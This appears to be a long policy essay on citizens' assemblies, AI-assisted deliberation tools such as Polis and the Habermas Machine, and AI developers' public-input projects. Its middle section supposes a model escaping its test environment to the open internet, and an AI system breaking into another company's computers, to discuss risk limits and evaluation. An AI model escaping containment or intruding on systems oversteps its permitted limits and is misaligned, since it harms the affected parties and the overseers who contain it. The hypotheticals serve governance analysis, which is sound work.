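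The two sides therefore agree on more than their titles suggest. Like-minded people tend to become more extreme when they talk among themselves, and mixed groups with a moderator and balanced material usually don't. The studies don't establish how much of the difference is due to the mix of people, the moderator or the reading. The results are also hard to apply to citizens' assemblies. Fishkin and colleagues say that participants in deliberative polls are free from pressure to go along with the crowd because they don't have to produce a joint text. Members of a citizens' assembly do have to produce one, so they lack that protection unless they vote in secret.

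Opinion on regulating AI is already lopsided in some places. In a 2025 survey of French-speaking Switzerland, 70% of respondents wanted public authorities to regulate AI development strictly and only 12% disagreed. If organisers randomly assigned a sample like that to tables of eight, about 36% of the tables would have nobody who disagreed. Those tables would resemble the Boulder groups more than the Dallas ones. Organisers could spread the dissenters across tables, or at least make sure an expert presents their case.

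### What assemblies on AI have concluded

That survey was the first stage of a citizens' assembly described in EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). The centre, part of a technical university in Lausanne, ran the assembly with the University of Geneva. They wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people, and 177 (2.5%) were willing and able to attend. A weighted lottery chose 40 of them, who met for four full days over two weekends in November 2025.

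The organisers asked members for their concerns and expectations about AI and for concrete proposals. Members heard from experts and two national politicians, sorted their concerns into eight topics, cut these to five, and then drafted and voted on proposals. The organisers count 20 proposals, including a federal office for AI, an independent audit body, a label for work made by humans, and a tax or levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses. Members also asked for help for people who lose their jobs to AI.

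At the end, 39 members rated the assembly in a questionnaire. On a scale up to 11, they gave an average of 10.1 for respect, 9.7 for the facilitators' handling of opposing arguments, 10.4 for satisfaction with the final report and 9.8 for EPFL's neutrality. The high neutrality score cannot settle whether EPFL influenced the proposals, because members cannot easily notice what an organiser has left out. The centre's own professor gave the main introductory talk, and one proposal asks for lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL as the first example. Members may well have wanted this anyway, since 57% of the survey's respondents already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly. Choosing which evidence to present is a problem for every assembly.

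On average, members said they viewed AI more favourably after the four days. Participants in Arnesen and colleagues' poll had also become more supportive of government use of AI. Two events are too few to show that deliberation generally has this effect. Neither dealt mainly with the most dangerous forms of AI, and members who spent four days on sabotage by AI systems might well come to view AI less favourably.

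Other public bodies have had comparable tasks. Belgium's 2024 panel met for one weekend more than the Swiss assembly. The UK People's Panel on AI, which Connected by Data organised in November 2023 around the government's AI safety summit, had only 11 members. In Ireland, a jury of 24 considered AI in health care between September and December 2024. Its 25 recommendations included strong legislation, and it insisted that AI should always work alongside humans, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025).

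Larger panels have covered AI as one subject among several. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that about 150 Europeans met for three sessions on the resilience of democracy and made 23 recommendations. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* (Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Canadian assemblies on democratic expression asked for a digital services regulator and more transparency in algorithmic decisions.

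A deliberative poll in October 2025 considered the most specific question, which was about Colorado's AI law. The law covers algorithms that help make decisions about people in areas such as work, housing and health care. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The control groups make this a much better test of the effects of deliberation than an exit questionnaire. But the Colorado group was small, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points even if it was a perfect random sample. Stanford has also run forums with AI developers, including one on AI agents in November 2025.

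No public assembly chosen by lottery appears to have had a mandate to decide whether AI development should pause, how much catastrophic risk is acceptable or whether anyone should build superintelligence. The Swiss assembly could have raised these questions itself. In the survey that preceded it, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The assembly's members wrote that AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics" and called for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions independently. Yet none of their proposals concerns the training of frontier models, perhaps because the members were addressing Swiss society and politicians, who have little control over that training.

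The nearest thing to an assembly on extreme risk was a five-week inquiry into AI risk that did not choose its participants by lottery. Project Save the World, a Canadian peace group, held it from late October 2025 for members who signed up, according to Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The inquiry recommended, among other things, a global assembly chosen by lottery. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Ireland's parliamentary committee on AI has also called for a citizens' assembly, most recently in June 2026. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls for one in the UK, following a one-day event for 99 stakeholders.

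There is decent evidence that ordinary people can discuss AI in hospitals, offices and government, but none yet on how they would handle a decision about frontier AI. Any view on that has to be based on what such a decision would require of them.

### Four tasks and three limits

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* separates four tasks that people often lump together as AI governance: setting values and an acceptable level of risk, diagnosing a technical incident, choosing an emergency response, and reviewing afterwards whether institutions behaved properly. Time, expertise and secrecy limit what an assembly can do in each.

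| Task | Time available | Expertise needed | Secret or hazardous information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting values and acceptable risk | Months, if work starts early | Clear explanations from specialists | Seldom needed |
| Diagnosing an incident | Hours or days | Specialist skill | Usually essential |
| Choosing an emergency response | Hours or days | Specialist advice | Often needed |
| Reviewing conduct | Months | Clear explanations from specialists | Needed in part |

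An assembly is best suited to setting values, but it also has to consider likely consequences. To decide how much risk is acceptable, members need to know what they would gain by accepting it and what they would lose by waiting. For example, waiting might delay new medicines or let a less careful developer take the lead. Experts disagree about all of this, and if one puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and another puts it close to zero, members have no simple way to choose between them. They can still decide how cautious to be when experts disagree, because that is a judgement about values.

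Assemblies are least suited to diagnosing what went wrong. If an AI system has broken into another company's computers, investigators have to read its logs, find the weakness it used and stop the system from doing it again. The forum post points out that giving an assembly the necessary information could also be dangerous. For instance, a description of how a model escaped from a secure environment could help someone get another model out.

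Members with security clearance could see more, but vetting takes time and would exclude some of the people the lottery is meant to include. In a global assembly it would be close to impossible, because the United States and China would not clear each other's citizens to read their secrets. Cleared members would also be unable to explain their reasons to the public, which would have to trust them much as it now has to trust officials.

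Citizens' assemblies are hard to use for emergency decisions mainly because they are slow. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a blog post in favour of sortition, claims that panels can reconvene fast enough to keep up with technology.

 

A standing panel would save the months that recruitment takes. The 2026 global assembly took about half a year from selecting locations on the map to holding its last session. But while an incident was under way, panel members would still have to learn what had happened, through interpreters and across time zones.

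An assembly can do some of this work before an emergency. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* describes a citizens' jury in Brussels that considered an imaginary AI system for sharing out electricity during a partial power cut. The organisers used speculative fiction and AI-generated images to make the scenario concrete. An AI assembly could decide in the same way which powers officials should have if a model got out of control, such as ordering a data centre to shut down. The real emergency may look nothing like the imagined one, so emergency orders could expire after, say, 30 days unless a standing panel renewed them.

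Members have more time when they review conduct, and they can question the people involved. But they depend on records kept by the institution under review, and on someone else's decisions about what to redact.

### May a developer resume a paused training run?

Suppose a developer stopped training a model because it escaped its test environment and reached the open internet, and has now repaired the fault and wants to continue. No assembly could decide in a weekend whether training should resume, but the decision can be split into a limit on risk, a technical finding and a later review.

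An assembly would have set the limit months before. It might have said that training may resume only if the chance of another escape is less than 1 in 1,000. That wording doesn't specify whether the limit applies to each task in training or to the whole run. If the rest of the run consists of a million tasks, a 1 in 1,000 chance per task means about 1,000 escapes. Keeping the chance below 1 in 1,000 for the whole run would require a chance per task of about one in a billion. Members don't need to understand machine learning to choose between the two limits, but somebody has to tell them that there is a choice.

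Independent evaluators would then test the repaired system. If it completed about 3,000 test tasks without an escape, the evaluators could be 95% confident that the chance of escape per task was below 1 in 1,000, provided the tests resembled real training. To show with the same confidence that the chance was below one in a billion, they would need about three billion tests without an escape. In practice, they would have to inspect the barriers around the model and judge how likely these were to fail, and two competent teams could easily reach different answers.

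An assembly that sets a limit on AI risk could lose much of its authority to the evaluators who apply that limit. When a parliament sets a legal alcohol limit for drivers, the police only have to take a breathalyser reading. No equivalent instrument exists for the risk of an AI system escaping, so evaluators would have to interpret the limit as well as apply it. If the limit were as vague as "acceptably safe", they would in effect be setting it themselves.

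The assembly could keep more control by also deciding what happens when the evidence is unclear. For instance, it could require evaluations from two independent teams and specify whether both must approve a run. If each team wrongly approves an unsafe run 20% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, requiring both approvals lets through 4% of unsafe runs, while requiring only one lets through 36%. But if each team also wrongly rejects a safe run 20% of the time, requiring both approvals blocks 36% of safe runs, while requiring only one blocks 4%. Choosing between these errors is a judgement about values, and evaluators would find the resulting rule harder to reinterpret than a probability. The assembly would also want a say in who appoints the evaluators, since a developer that picked both teams could choose lenient ones.

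Some months later, a public panel would review the decision. The panel would need to see what the evaluators knew, how they interpreted the limit and whether anyone objected, with dangerous technical details removed. It should give little weight to whether anything went wrong, because a run with a 1 in 100 chance of an escape, ten times the assembly's limit for a whole run, would still finish without one 99 times out of 100. If the panel found that the evaluators had interpreted the limit too loosely, the assembly could tighten its wording or ask for different evaluators. By then the model would already exist, so the change would apply only to the next one.

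## Can AI tools extend deliberation to millions of people?

A citizens' assembly could set the conditions for restarting a training run, but it would leave out almost everyone affected by the result. James Fishkin treats this as part of a wider trilemma. A democracy would ideally have political equality, where every voice counts the same, along with mass participation and real deliberation, but a procedure that achieves two of these usually fails at the third.

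A referendum gives millions of people an equal vote, but few of them have much reason to study the question, because a single vote almost never changes the outcome. An open online forum lets any number of people argue at length, but those who take part are rarely typical of the population. A mini-public chosen by lot treats people roughly equally and lets its members deliberate, but it involves only a few hundred people.

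In 2004 Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a way to have all three: a national holiday on which the government would pay citizens to discuss public issues near their homes. Critics thought the idea utopian because of the cost. A million people meeting in groups of ten would need 100,000 moderators, and someone would have to make sense of 100,000 conversations. AI tools might make both jobs cheaper.

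### Polis: votes on short statements

In Polis, the best-known tool, the convener starts with some short statements about an issue. Participants see one at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They cannot reply to each other, but they can add their own statements, of up to 140 characters, for others to vote on.

The software arranges the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It uses the table to place participants on a two-dimensional map, with those who voted alike close together, then divides the participants into two to five opinion groups. The organisers get the map, the statements that divide the groups and the statements that all the groups tend to support.

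Polis ranks the shared statements by a score called group-informed consensus. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, a guide from the non-profit behind Polis, gives the derivation. For each group, the software estimates the chance that a random member would agree with the statement, and it then multiplies the estimates together:

score = product over all groups of (agreements + 1) / (votes + 2)

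The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one-half before anyone votes and keep the first few votes from having too much effect. Suppose there are two groups of 100 voters. If 90 people in one group and 40 in the other agree with a statement, it scores 91/102 × 41/102, or about 0.36. If 65 people in each group agree with another statement, it scores 66/102 × 66/102, or about 0.42. Average support is 65% in both cases, but the second statement ranks higher because its support is evenly split between the groups. A small group united against a statement can keep its score low, however popular the statement is with everyone else.

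The score depends heavily on how the software divides people into groups. If it had divided the same 200 people so that each group contained 65 supporters of the first statement, that statement would also have scored 0.42 without anyone changing a vote. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) points out another problem. When groups differ in size, a measure designed to reward even support can give a higher score to uneven support. Suppose that 60 of 100 people support a statement, and that the groups have 70 and 30 members. Leaving out the added 1 and 2, the statement scores 0.36 if 60% of each group support it, but 0.43 if everyone in the small group and only 30 of the 70 in the large group support it.

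To remedy this, they divide the participants many times, each time by their votes on one of the other statements, and average the results. In tests on real votes, missing votes affected the scores of Blair and colleagues much less than those of Polis. Missing votes are common because participants see only some of the statements. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) gives the example of Taiwan's consultation on ridesharing, where participants submitted 197 comments but voted on an average of only about 11 each.

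*It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations, including some of the best known. The median conversation had 332 participants and ran for 11 days. The typical participant cast 28 votes in a first session of about four minutes, and fewer than one in ten demonstrably returned for another session. The largest conversation, which a German left-wing movement held in 2018, had over 33,000 participants, far more than any assembly but far short of millions.

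Gelauff also recalculated the opinion groups from the final votes. Polis updates its groups continuously, starting each time from the previous ones, so the result depends partly on the order in which votes arrived. In 42 of the 112 conversations he could check, the recalculation produced a different number of groups. He doesn't claim that the new number was more correct. But organisers often present the groups as a discovery about the public, and his results suggest they should at least test whether another reasonable calculation produces the same ones.

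The software also influences which statements people see. Under its usual formula, a statement that all ten voters agreed with gets 121 times the priority of an otherwise similar one that all ten rejected. About 82% of the statements in Gelauff's data drew more agreement than disagreement. The formula may explain part of that, but he could not establish how much.

*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) presents the Polis software as a way to scale up deliberation. The philosopher Bernard Reber (2025) complains in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* that most platforms of this kind offer "improved surveys rather than deliberative tools". He has a point, since four minutes of voting leaves no time to hear evidence or answer an objection. The Computational Democracy Project, which makes the software, accepts in *Criticisms of the Methodology*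 that people can reasonably ask whether it surveys opinion or builds consensus. The project also says that organisers usually pass the results to a dialogue among citizens, stakeholders or decision-makers. Austria did something similar in 2022, when more than 5,000 people took part in five Polis conversations alongside a national climate assembly.

### Discussion without a human moderator

Other tools keep the conversation between participants but automate the moderator. The software divides people into small video or audio groups, tracks who has spoken and prompts those who haven't. Stanford's AI-assisted platform is one example. Barry and colleagues report that exercises on it shifted participants' opinions and increased their trust in democratic processes.

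*Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, published by the think tank Demos in January 2026, describes a British trial that tested discussions with and without human facilitators. Demos is running the €1 million Waves project with local councils and technology groups. In Camden, a London borough, more than 1,200 residents first said what would matter most to them if they or a loved one needed care. The organisers then randomly selected 41 of them, in proportions that reflected the borough's population, for three online sessions. The wider public commented on this group's ideas before the group deliberated a final time.

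Facilitators ran some of the small-group discussions. In others, participants managed the conversation themselves, and the software prompted anyone who had not spoken. Some of these groups sat in silence at first but improved with practice. Across the sessions, 83–93% of participants agreed that they had opportunities to share their views in the discussions without a facilitator. However, one participant noticed that two others "hardly said a word", and several found 10 to 15 minutes too long.

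The satisfaction figures are encouraging, but they are averages, which can hide the experience of the few people who stay silent and most need a facilitator. Demos gives no matching figure for discussions with a facilitator, so it is hard to tell how much participants lost by not having one. With 41 participants, staff could listen in and notice when a group was struggling. They could not do that for 100,000 groups, so the software would have to detect the struggling ones.

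### Letting a model write the group's statement

Even if a million people could hold good discussions, somebody would have to combine the results. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published a system for this called the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher of public debate. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include several of the system's developers, explains how it works.

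Each participant writes a short paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts perhaps 32 group statements meant to express common ground. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines these rankings to choose the best ones. The participants then rank the leading drafts themselves and criticise the winner. The system uses their criticisms to write new drafts, and the participants vote again. The procedure takes about 15 minutes per question.

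In experiments with groups of up to five people in the UK, participants modestly preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that about 56% chose the AI statement. The system took seconds, compared with several minutes for the human mediators. Groups were also less divided afterward, and results were similar in a demographically representative British sample. The first-round statements gave minority views proportional weight, and those written after the criticisms gave them somewhat more.

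However, the participants never spoke to one another, and the system did not fact-check what they wrote. If most of a group believed something false about AI, a statement that fairly reflected their opinions would repeat it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also reports an objection from the critic Volpe, who argues that a system built to maximise agreement conflicts with Habermas's own theory, in which deliberation need not aim at consensus. If the question were whether to pause AI development, for example, nearly everyone could endorse a statement that AI should be safe without deciding whether to pause.

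Tessler and colleagues worry that large groups would get short, bland statements, so they suggest working in stages. A thousand people could form 100 tables of ten, and the system would write a statement for each table. It would then merge these statements ten at a time, and finally merge the ten results into one. People could inspect the text at each stage to see what had happened to their views.

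For a million people, this method would take six stages and produce 111,111 statements. Small errors would build up. If each stage had a 90% chance of keeping a point that matters to a minority, that point would have about a 53% chance of reaching the final text. The developers tested only single groups, so their experiments don't show whether the system would do better or worse than this.

Later research on ordinary language models raises some concerns. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on 3,000 opinions about ten public questions. The models' summaries tended to under-represent minority positions, and the order of the opinions affected the result. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) describes how summaries of parliamentary debates can also under-represent speakers because of when they spoke.

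These results are consistent with the British experiments, because the Habermas Machine doesn't only summarise opinions but also checks its drafts against how it predicts each person would rank them. Its developers found that this step contributed most to its success. A chatbot that is just given many opinions and asked to find common ground lacks that protection. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), which supports using AI in deliberation, still warns about false consensus and recommends that researchers measure the quality of deliberation instead of user satisfaction.

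AI mediation may also put people off. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that some groups can be much less willing to accept it than others. If those groups are also the most suspicious of AI, a consultation about AI that relies on AI mediators would lose many of the people it most needs to hear from.

### Choosing several statements instead of one

Generative social choice, a method from Fish and colleagues, produces a short list of statements instead of a single text. Again, participants write freely, and a language model proposes statements and predicts how people would rate them. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) says the method guarantees that the list will represent opinions proportionally.

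Suppose 100 people take part and the list has room for five statements, so each statement represents 20 people. Sixty want AI development to slow down and 40 don't. If the organisers choose the five most popular statements, all five could come from the 60. A proportional method would give three places to the 60 and two to the 40. More generally, the list shouldn't leave out a statement that 20 or more people would all clearly prefer to the ones representing them.

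The mathematical proof assumes that the language model can find the right statement for any group and correctly judge how each person would rate it. Real models make mistakes at both tasks, which weakens the guarantee. The method also leaves the disagreement unsettled. This suits a consultation whose results go to an assembly, since members would see the main positions and roughly how many people hold each one. A body that has to give a developer a yes or no could start from the list, but would still have to reach a decision.

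### Landemore's three-tier plan

In August 2026, Landemore proposed a plan that combines fast AI tools with slower human deliberation. Its first tier would be a quick online consultation through the chatbots that people already use. OpenAI reported more than a billion monthly ChatGPT users in June 2026, and Google and Meta claim similar numbers for their assistants. The chatbots would ask people what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. Within months, models would turn the answers into an interim global constitution for AI.

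People would then test and rewrite that draft in live online discussions with AI facilitators. Finally, countries would hold local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly would ratify, amend or replace the earlier text. She cites Anthropic's public-input exercise with about 1,000 Americans and its AI interviews with nearly 81,000 Claude users as evidence that the chatbot stage can work.

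| Stage | Mass participation | Political equality | Deliberation between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot consultation | Yes, potentially hundreds of millions | No, because non-users have no voice | No |
| Live online discussion | Possibly, if AI facilitators work at scale | Depends on recruitment | Yes |
| Citizens' assemblies | No | Roughly, through the lottery | Yes |
| Referendums | Yes | Yes, among eligible voters | Not as part of the procedure |

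The plan is meant to avoid the trilemma by achieving different goals at different stages. This could work if there is time for the later stages to correct the earlier ones. But if time is as short as Landemore fears, the interim text may be the only one that exists when governments and companies make their decisions. The chatbot stage therefore has to be reasonably trustworthy by itself.

### Problems with the chatbot consultation

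A billion users are about 12% of the world's population. If 60% of them favoured fast AI development but 40% of everyone else did, the consultation would show a clear majority for a position that about 42% of the world holds. As with a biased pool of volunteers, a larger sample would not correct the bias. The three platforms Landemore names are all American, so including China would probably require Chinese developers to cooperate, and she invites them to help.

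She accepts that such a text would have limited legitimacy, but points out that most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected them without discarding them. That is a fair answer to anyone who demands a perfect process before starting. But the people those constitutions excluded often waited generations for the correction, and a decision to build a dangerous system might be irreversible by then.

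The models may also distort the answers they receive. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading models with survey respondents in 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and some models' answers were more secular or individualist than those of any society in the survey. Landemore would publish results by region, so that a global average didn't hide differences, and rely on people to correct the text later. But a model with narrow values could still misread the answers from every region in the same way.

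A related problem is that readers of the final constitution could not easily tell whether a clause came from many users, a few users, or the model itself. Tessler and colleagues note that it is already difficult to check whether a statement based on 1,000 opinions includes invented ones. Landemore proposes having several models debate the draft, which might leave a record of the positions they considered and abandoned. She also suggests using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and wants the models to justify their choices in terms people can evaluate.

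A debate between models helps only if they make different mistakes, and there is some evidence that they don't. Low and colleagues run Habermolt, a public platform where AI agents deliberate on behalf of absent users. The agents' opinions were more alike (average similarity 0.745) than opinions based on a fresh interview with the user about the topic (0.649). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 agents began with the same four words. Agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as similar. The comparison includes only 33 interview-based opinions, and it concerns agents that speak for people rather than models that summarise people's views. Still, it makes a panel of different companies' models look like a weaker safeguard.

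A better check would be to publish the answers, with personal details removed, and let independent teams write their own drafts from them. Readers could be more confident that a clause reflected the answers if it appeared in most of the drafts.

Independent access matters even more because AI developers would own the channel. They have a direct interest in what the constitution says about them, and they could influence it through the wording or order of questions, or through a model's tone when somebody asks for a ban. They could also influence it by accident. From March 2025 to July 2026, a bug in Polis switched off its usual method of choosing which statements to show. Gelauff could study the bug because the code is open to inspection, but outsiders would have little chance of finding a similar fault in a commercial chatbot.

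Landemore concedes that a few companies would still control the models. She proposes that the United Nations convene the concluding global assembly, so that a process begun by companies doesn't end under their ownership, and that governments provide official standing and money. Public oversight at the end could remove a biased clause, but it would be less effective at finding what the chatbots failed to ask or left out of the draft. The UN or another independent body would therefore need to be involved from the beginning.

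### Simulated citizens

Organisers could save even more time by simulating the public instead of asking people. They give a language model survey answers or personal details, ask it to respond as each person would, and count the results. These results are predictions of what people would say, based on old data about them. Such a system could quickly predict answers for all 8.2 billion people.

Landemore's plan doesn't call for simulating participants, and she doesn't discuss the idea. But it would be an easy step to take. The Habermas Machine already predicts how participants would vote, although they then vote for themselves. A company with too few answers from rural Africa might be tempted to generate the missing ones with a model. In the essay series by Barry and colleagues, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticise simulations that replace people's participation with an algorithm's version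 of their voice.

Low and colleagues usefully distinguish a simulation from a delegate. On Habermolt, where agents act as delegates, users can read, change or withdraw what their agents submitted. Each week the platform emails them about one recent contribution, giving priority to any that seems likely to misrepresent them. People in a simulated public can't check or correct the answers a model gives for them, and may not know that it has answered. Simulations could help organisers find a confusing question before they send it out, but they can't show a government that anyone has agreed to a decision, because no one has been asked.

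## What have AI developers done with public input so far?

AI developers have consulted members of the public since at least 2022. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) reports that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all commissioned projects based on deliberative democracy by 2024. More have followed, including interviews with over 80,000 people in one week. The companies did this voluntarily and are not known to have promised in advance to follow the answers, so their record is a fair test of what developers do with public opinion when they are free to ignore it.

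### Turning votes into training principles

Public input has shaped a model most directly in Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. Anthropic was already training its Claude models on a list of written principles. The model compares pairs of replies and picks the one that better fits a principle, and further training makes such replies more likely. A different list should therefore produce a different model. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe drawing up a second list from the public's suggestions and training a model on it.

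A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population on age, gender, income and region, but its tools could not balance the sample by race. The researchers screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI, because a pilot without this screening had produced poor data. The sample therefore left out people whom AI might affect before they had heard of it.

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes an exercise that invited people to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants voted on short statements in Polis but could not discuss them. The researchers wrote the first 21 statements, basing seven on Anthropic's existing principles, and participants had to cast at least 30 votes before adding their own. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

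The researchers then cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that a constitution could not fulfil. For example, they dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. An AI agent with an email account does, so organisers could not drop that statement as easily today.

They ranked the remaining statements by Polis's consensus score and kept the highest-scoring ones until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The cut-off was 0.723. Polis had found two opinion groups, so a statement would score about that if 85% of each group supported it. The public constitution therefore contained almost nothing controversial. This made it easier to defend, but a developer has little need for a public mandate to adopt rules that nearly everyone already accepts.

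Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for training. For instance, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Two or three people did the splitting and merging independently and then resolved their disagreements. Participants did not vote on the finished text.

About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more of its principles described what the model should do than what it should avoid. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, so any consistent difference between the models should come from the principles.

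The public's model and the model with Anthropic's principles scored within half a percentage point of each other on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of social stereotyping. It also answered some questions that the other model avoided. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists consider the landing real, while the other model declined to answer.

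People who chatted with both models found them about equally helpful. A second comparison produced a small gap of 22 Elo points, which means that raters would prefer one model about 53% of the time. The paper treats this measure as harmlessness in its text but labels it harmfulness in its table, so it isn't clear which model did better.

Surprisingly, the public's model was 2 to 3 percentage points worse at reproducing the political opinions of Americans, across the range from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public's principles on impartiality made the model decline to give opinions more often. If so, the model may have done what participants wanted, since people can hold strong political views and still prefer a chatbot that stays out of politics.

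The researchers acknowledge that they gave every chosen statement the same weight, although participants surely cared about some more than others, and that they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. They also had no direct way to measure whether the model followed its constitution. They warn against treating the method as suitable for decisions about how a company is run or governed, which would include most AI transition decisions.

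The effect on Anthropic's products was modest. In 2024 the company added a principle about respecting disability rights to the constitution of its Claude 3 models and credited this research. That appears to be the only part of the public's text that Anthropic acknowledged using in a released model.

### Grants for ten prototypes

OpenAI began by paying outside teams to design methods for gathering public input. In May 2023 it announced grants of $100,000, and nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts in democratic governance chose ten. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes what they built, including video discussion tools, platforms for the public to audit AI models and the generative social choice method. Each team recruited its own participants, so the programme had no single sample or question.

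Some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI than other people, and that optimists tended to approve of how models behave. An online consultation may therefore overstate public approval of a developer's models. Most teams also struggled to reach people with poor internet access. The team from Rappler, a news organisation in the Philippines, found that speech recognition software worked badly in Tagalog and other local languages, which made discussions hard to transcribe.

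The Collective Dialogues team looked for policies that divided groups could all support. Among American participants, each of its guidelines won over 72% support from each of three groups (Democrats, Republicans and independents), even on vaccine information. But every session included a few people who thought it wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions, and majority voting produced a result they strongly opposed. Several teams also found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, so a developer that relies on a single consultation for years may be acting on outdated opinions.

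OpenAI said it would set up a Collective Alignment team, build a system for feeding public input into its models and run pilots with the grant teams' prototypes. Landemore, who advised the programme, wrote in August 2026 that it "never amounted to anything close to what OpenAI's reach could support". OpenAI did create the team, and a study on its main rulebook followed.

### The public and OpenAI's Model Spec

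OpenAI's rulebook is the Model Spec, its equivalent of a constitution. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants could explain their choices in their own language but had to read English. That requirement excludes most people in many countries, and their views probably differ from those of people who can read English.

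Participants read between five and twenty invented requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible replies to each and gave their reasons, all without seeing the Spec. A reasoning model then ranked the same replies according to the Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Participants and the model differed mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

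The 80% figure is less reliable than it looks. OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on human preference data, which may partly explain why it agreed with participants, regardless of the Spec's content. The Spec is also vague enough for two models to apply it differently. A more direct test would have been to show people the relevant rule and ask whether they accepted it.

Next, the researchers turned the disagreements into proposed edits in two ways. In the automated method, a model looked for patterns in the rankings, suggested edits and checked whether they brought the Spec closer to participants' preferences. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted edits, and a model checked these against the reasons participants had written. In one conversation, the researcher recognised that participants would want the chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent.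 The automated method missed this, although no researcher could read the responses of a million people.

OpenAI then reviewed the edits internally. It adopted some, postponed some and rejected others on principle or as infeasible. It distinguished clarifications, which reworded a rule without changing its aim, from changes of principle. The public had the least influence over the most important rules, the top-level ones that apply across OpenAI's whole platform, because OpenAI was least willing to change them.

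Reviewers considered whether a more permissive rule would allow mass manipulation and whether a model could reliably tell what a user intended. They also considered OpenAI's safety policy and product changes already under way. OpenAI points out that participants judged each reply in isolation. Someone might approve of a reply containing erotica without thinking about children's safety, or of a persuasive political message without imagining each voter receiving a slightly different version.

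These are reasonable grounds for caution, but participants had no chance to hear them. If they had discussed the risk of mass persuasion, some might have changed their minds, and others might have explained why they still wanted the rule relaxed. OpenAI would then have known whether it was overruling a first impression or a considered judgement. OpenAI also did not check the final proposals with participants, so it cannot be sure they wanted the edits it adopted.

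In January 2026 OpenAI's researchers released more of the study's data in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), including about 15,000 criteria, many written by participants, for good replies to 986 requests. The criteria often conflict. For a question on the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, for example, one criterion is that the model should avoid moral or religious commentary, and another is that it should explain the Islamic context.

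A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four compatible criteria per request. In a follow-up with 982 people, participants preferred the reply that better fitted the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short version often reflects the dominant views in the sample. They also state, accurately, that the criteria represent the participants and not OpenAI, which leaves the company free to use the criteria or not.

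### Discussions organised with Stanford

Meta's Community Forums are closer to a deliberative mini-public than anything Anthropic or OpenAI has done. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and polling firms recruit a representative sample in each country for a deliberative poll. Participants meet in groups of eight to ten on the lab's AI-assisted platform, and Meta provides internet access and childcare to those who need them.

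The first forum, a 2022 pilot on climate misinformation, involved 257 people in five countries. Another that year considered bullying and harassment in the metaverse, Meta's virtual-reality platform. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Science and Technology*, it involved more than 6,300 people from 32 countries. It was much larger than either global climate assembly.

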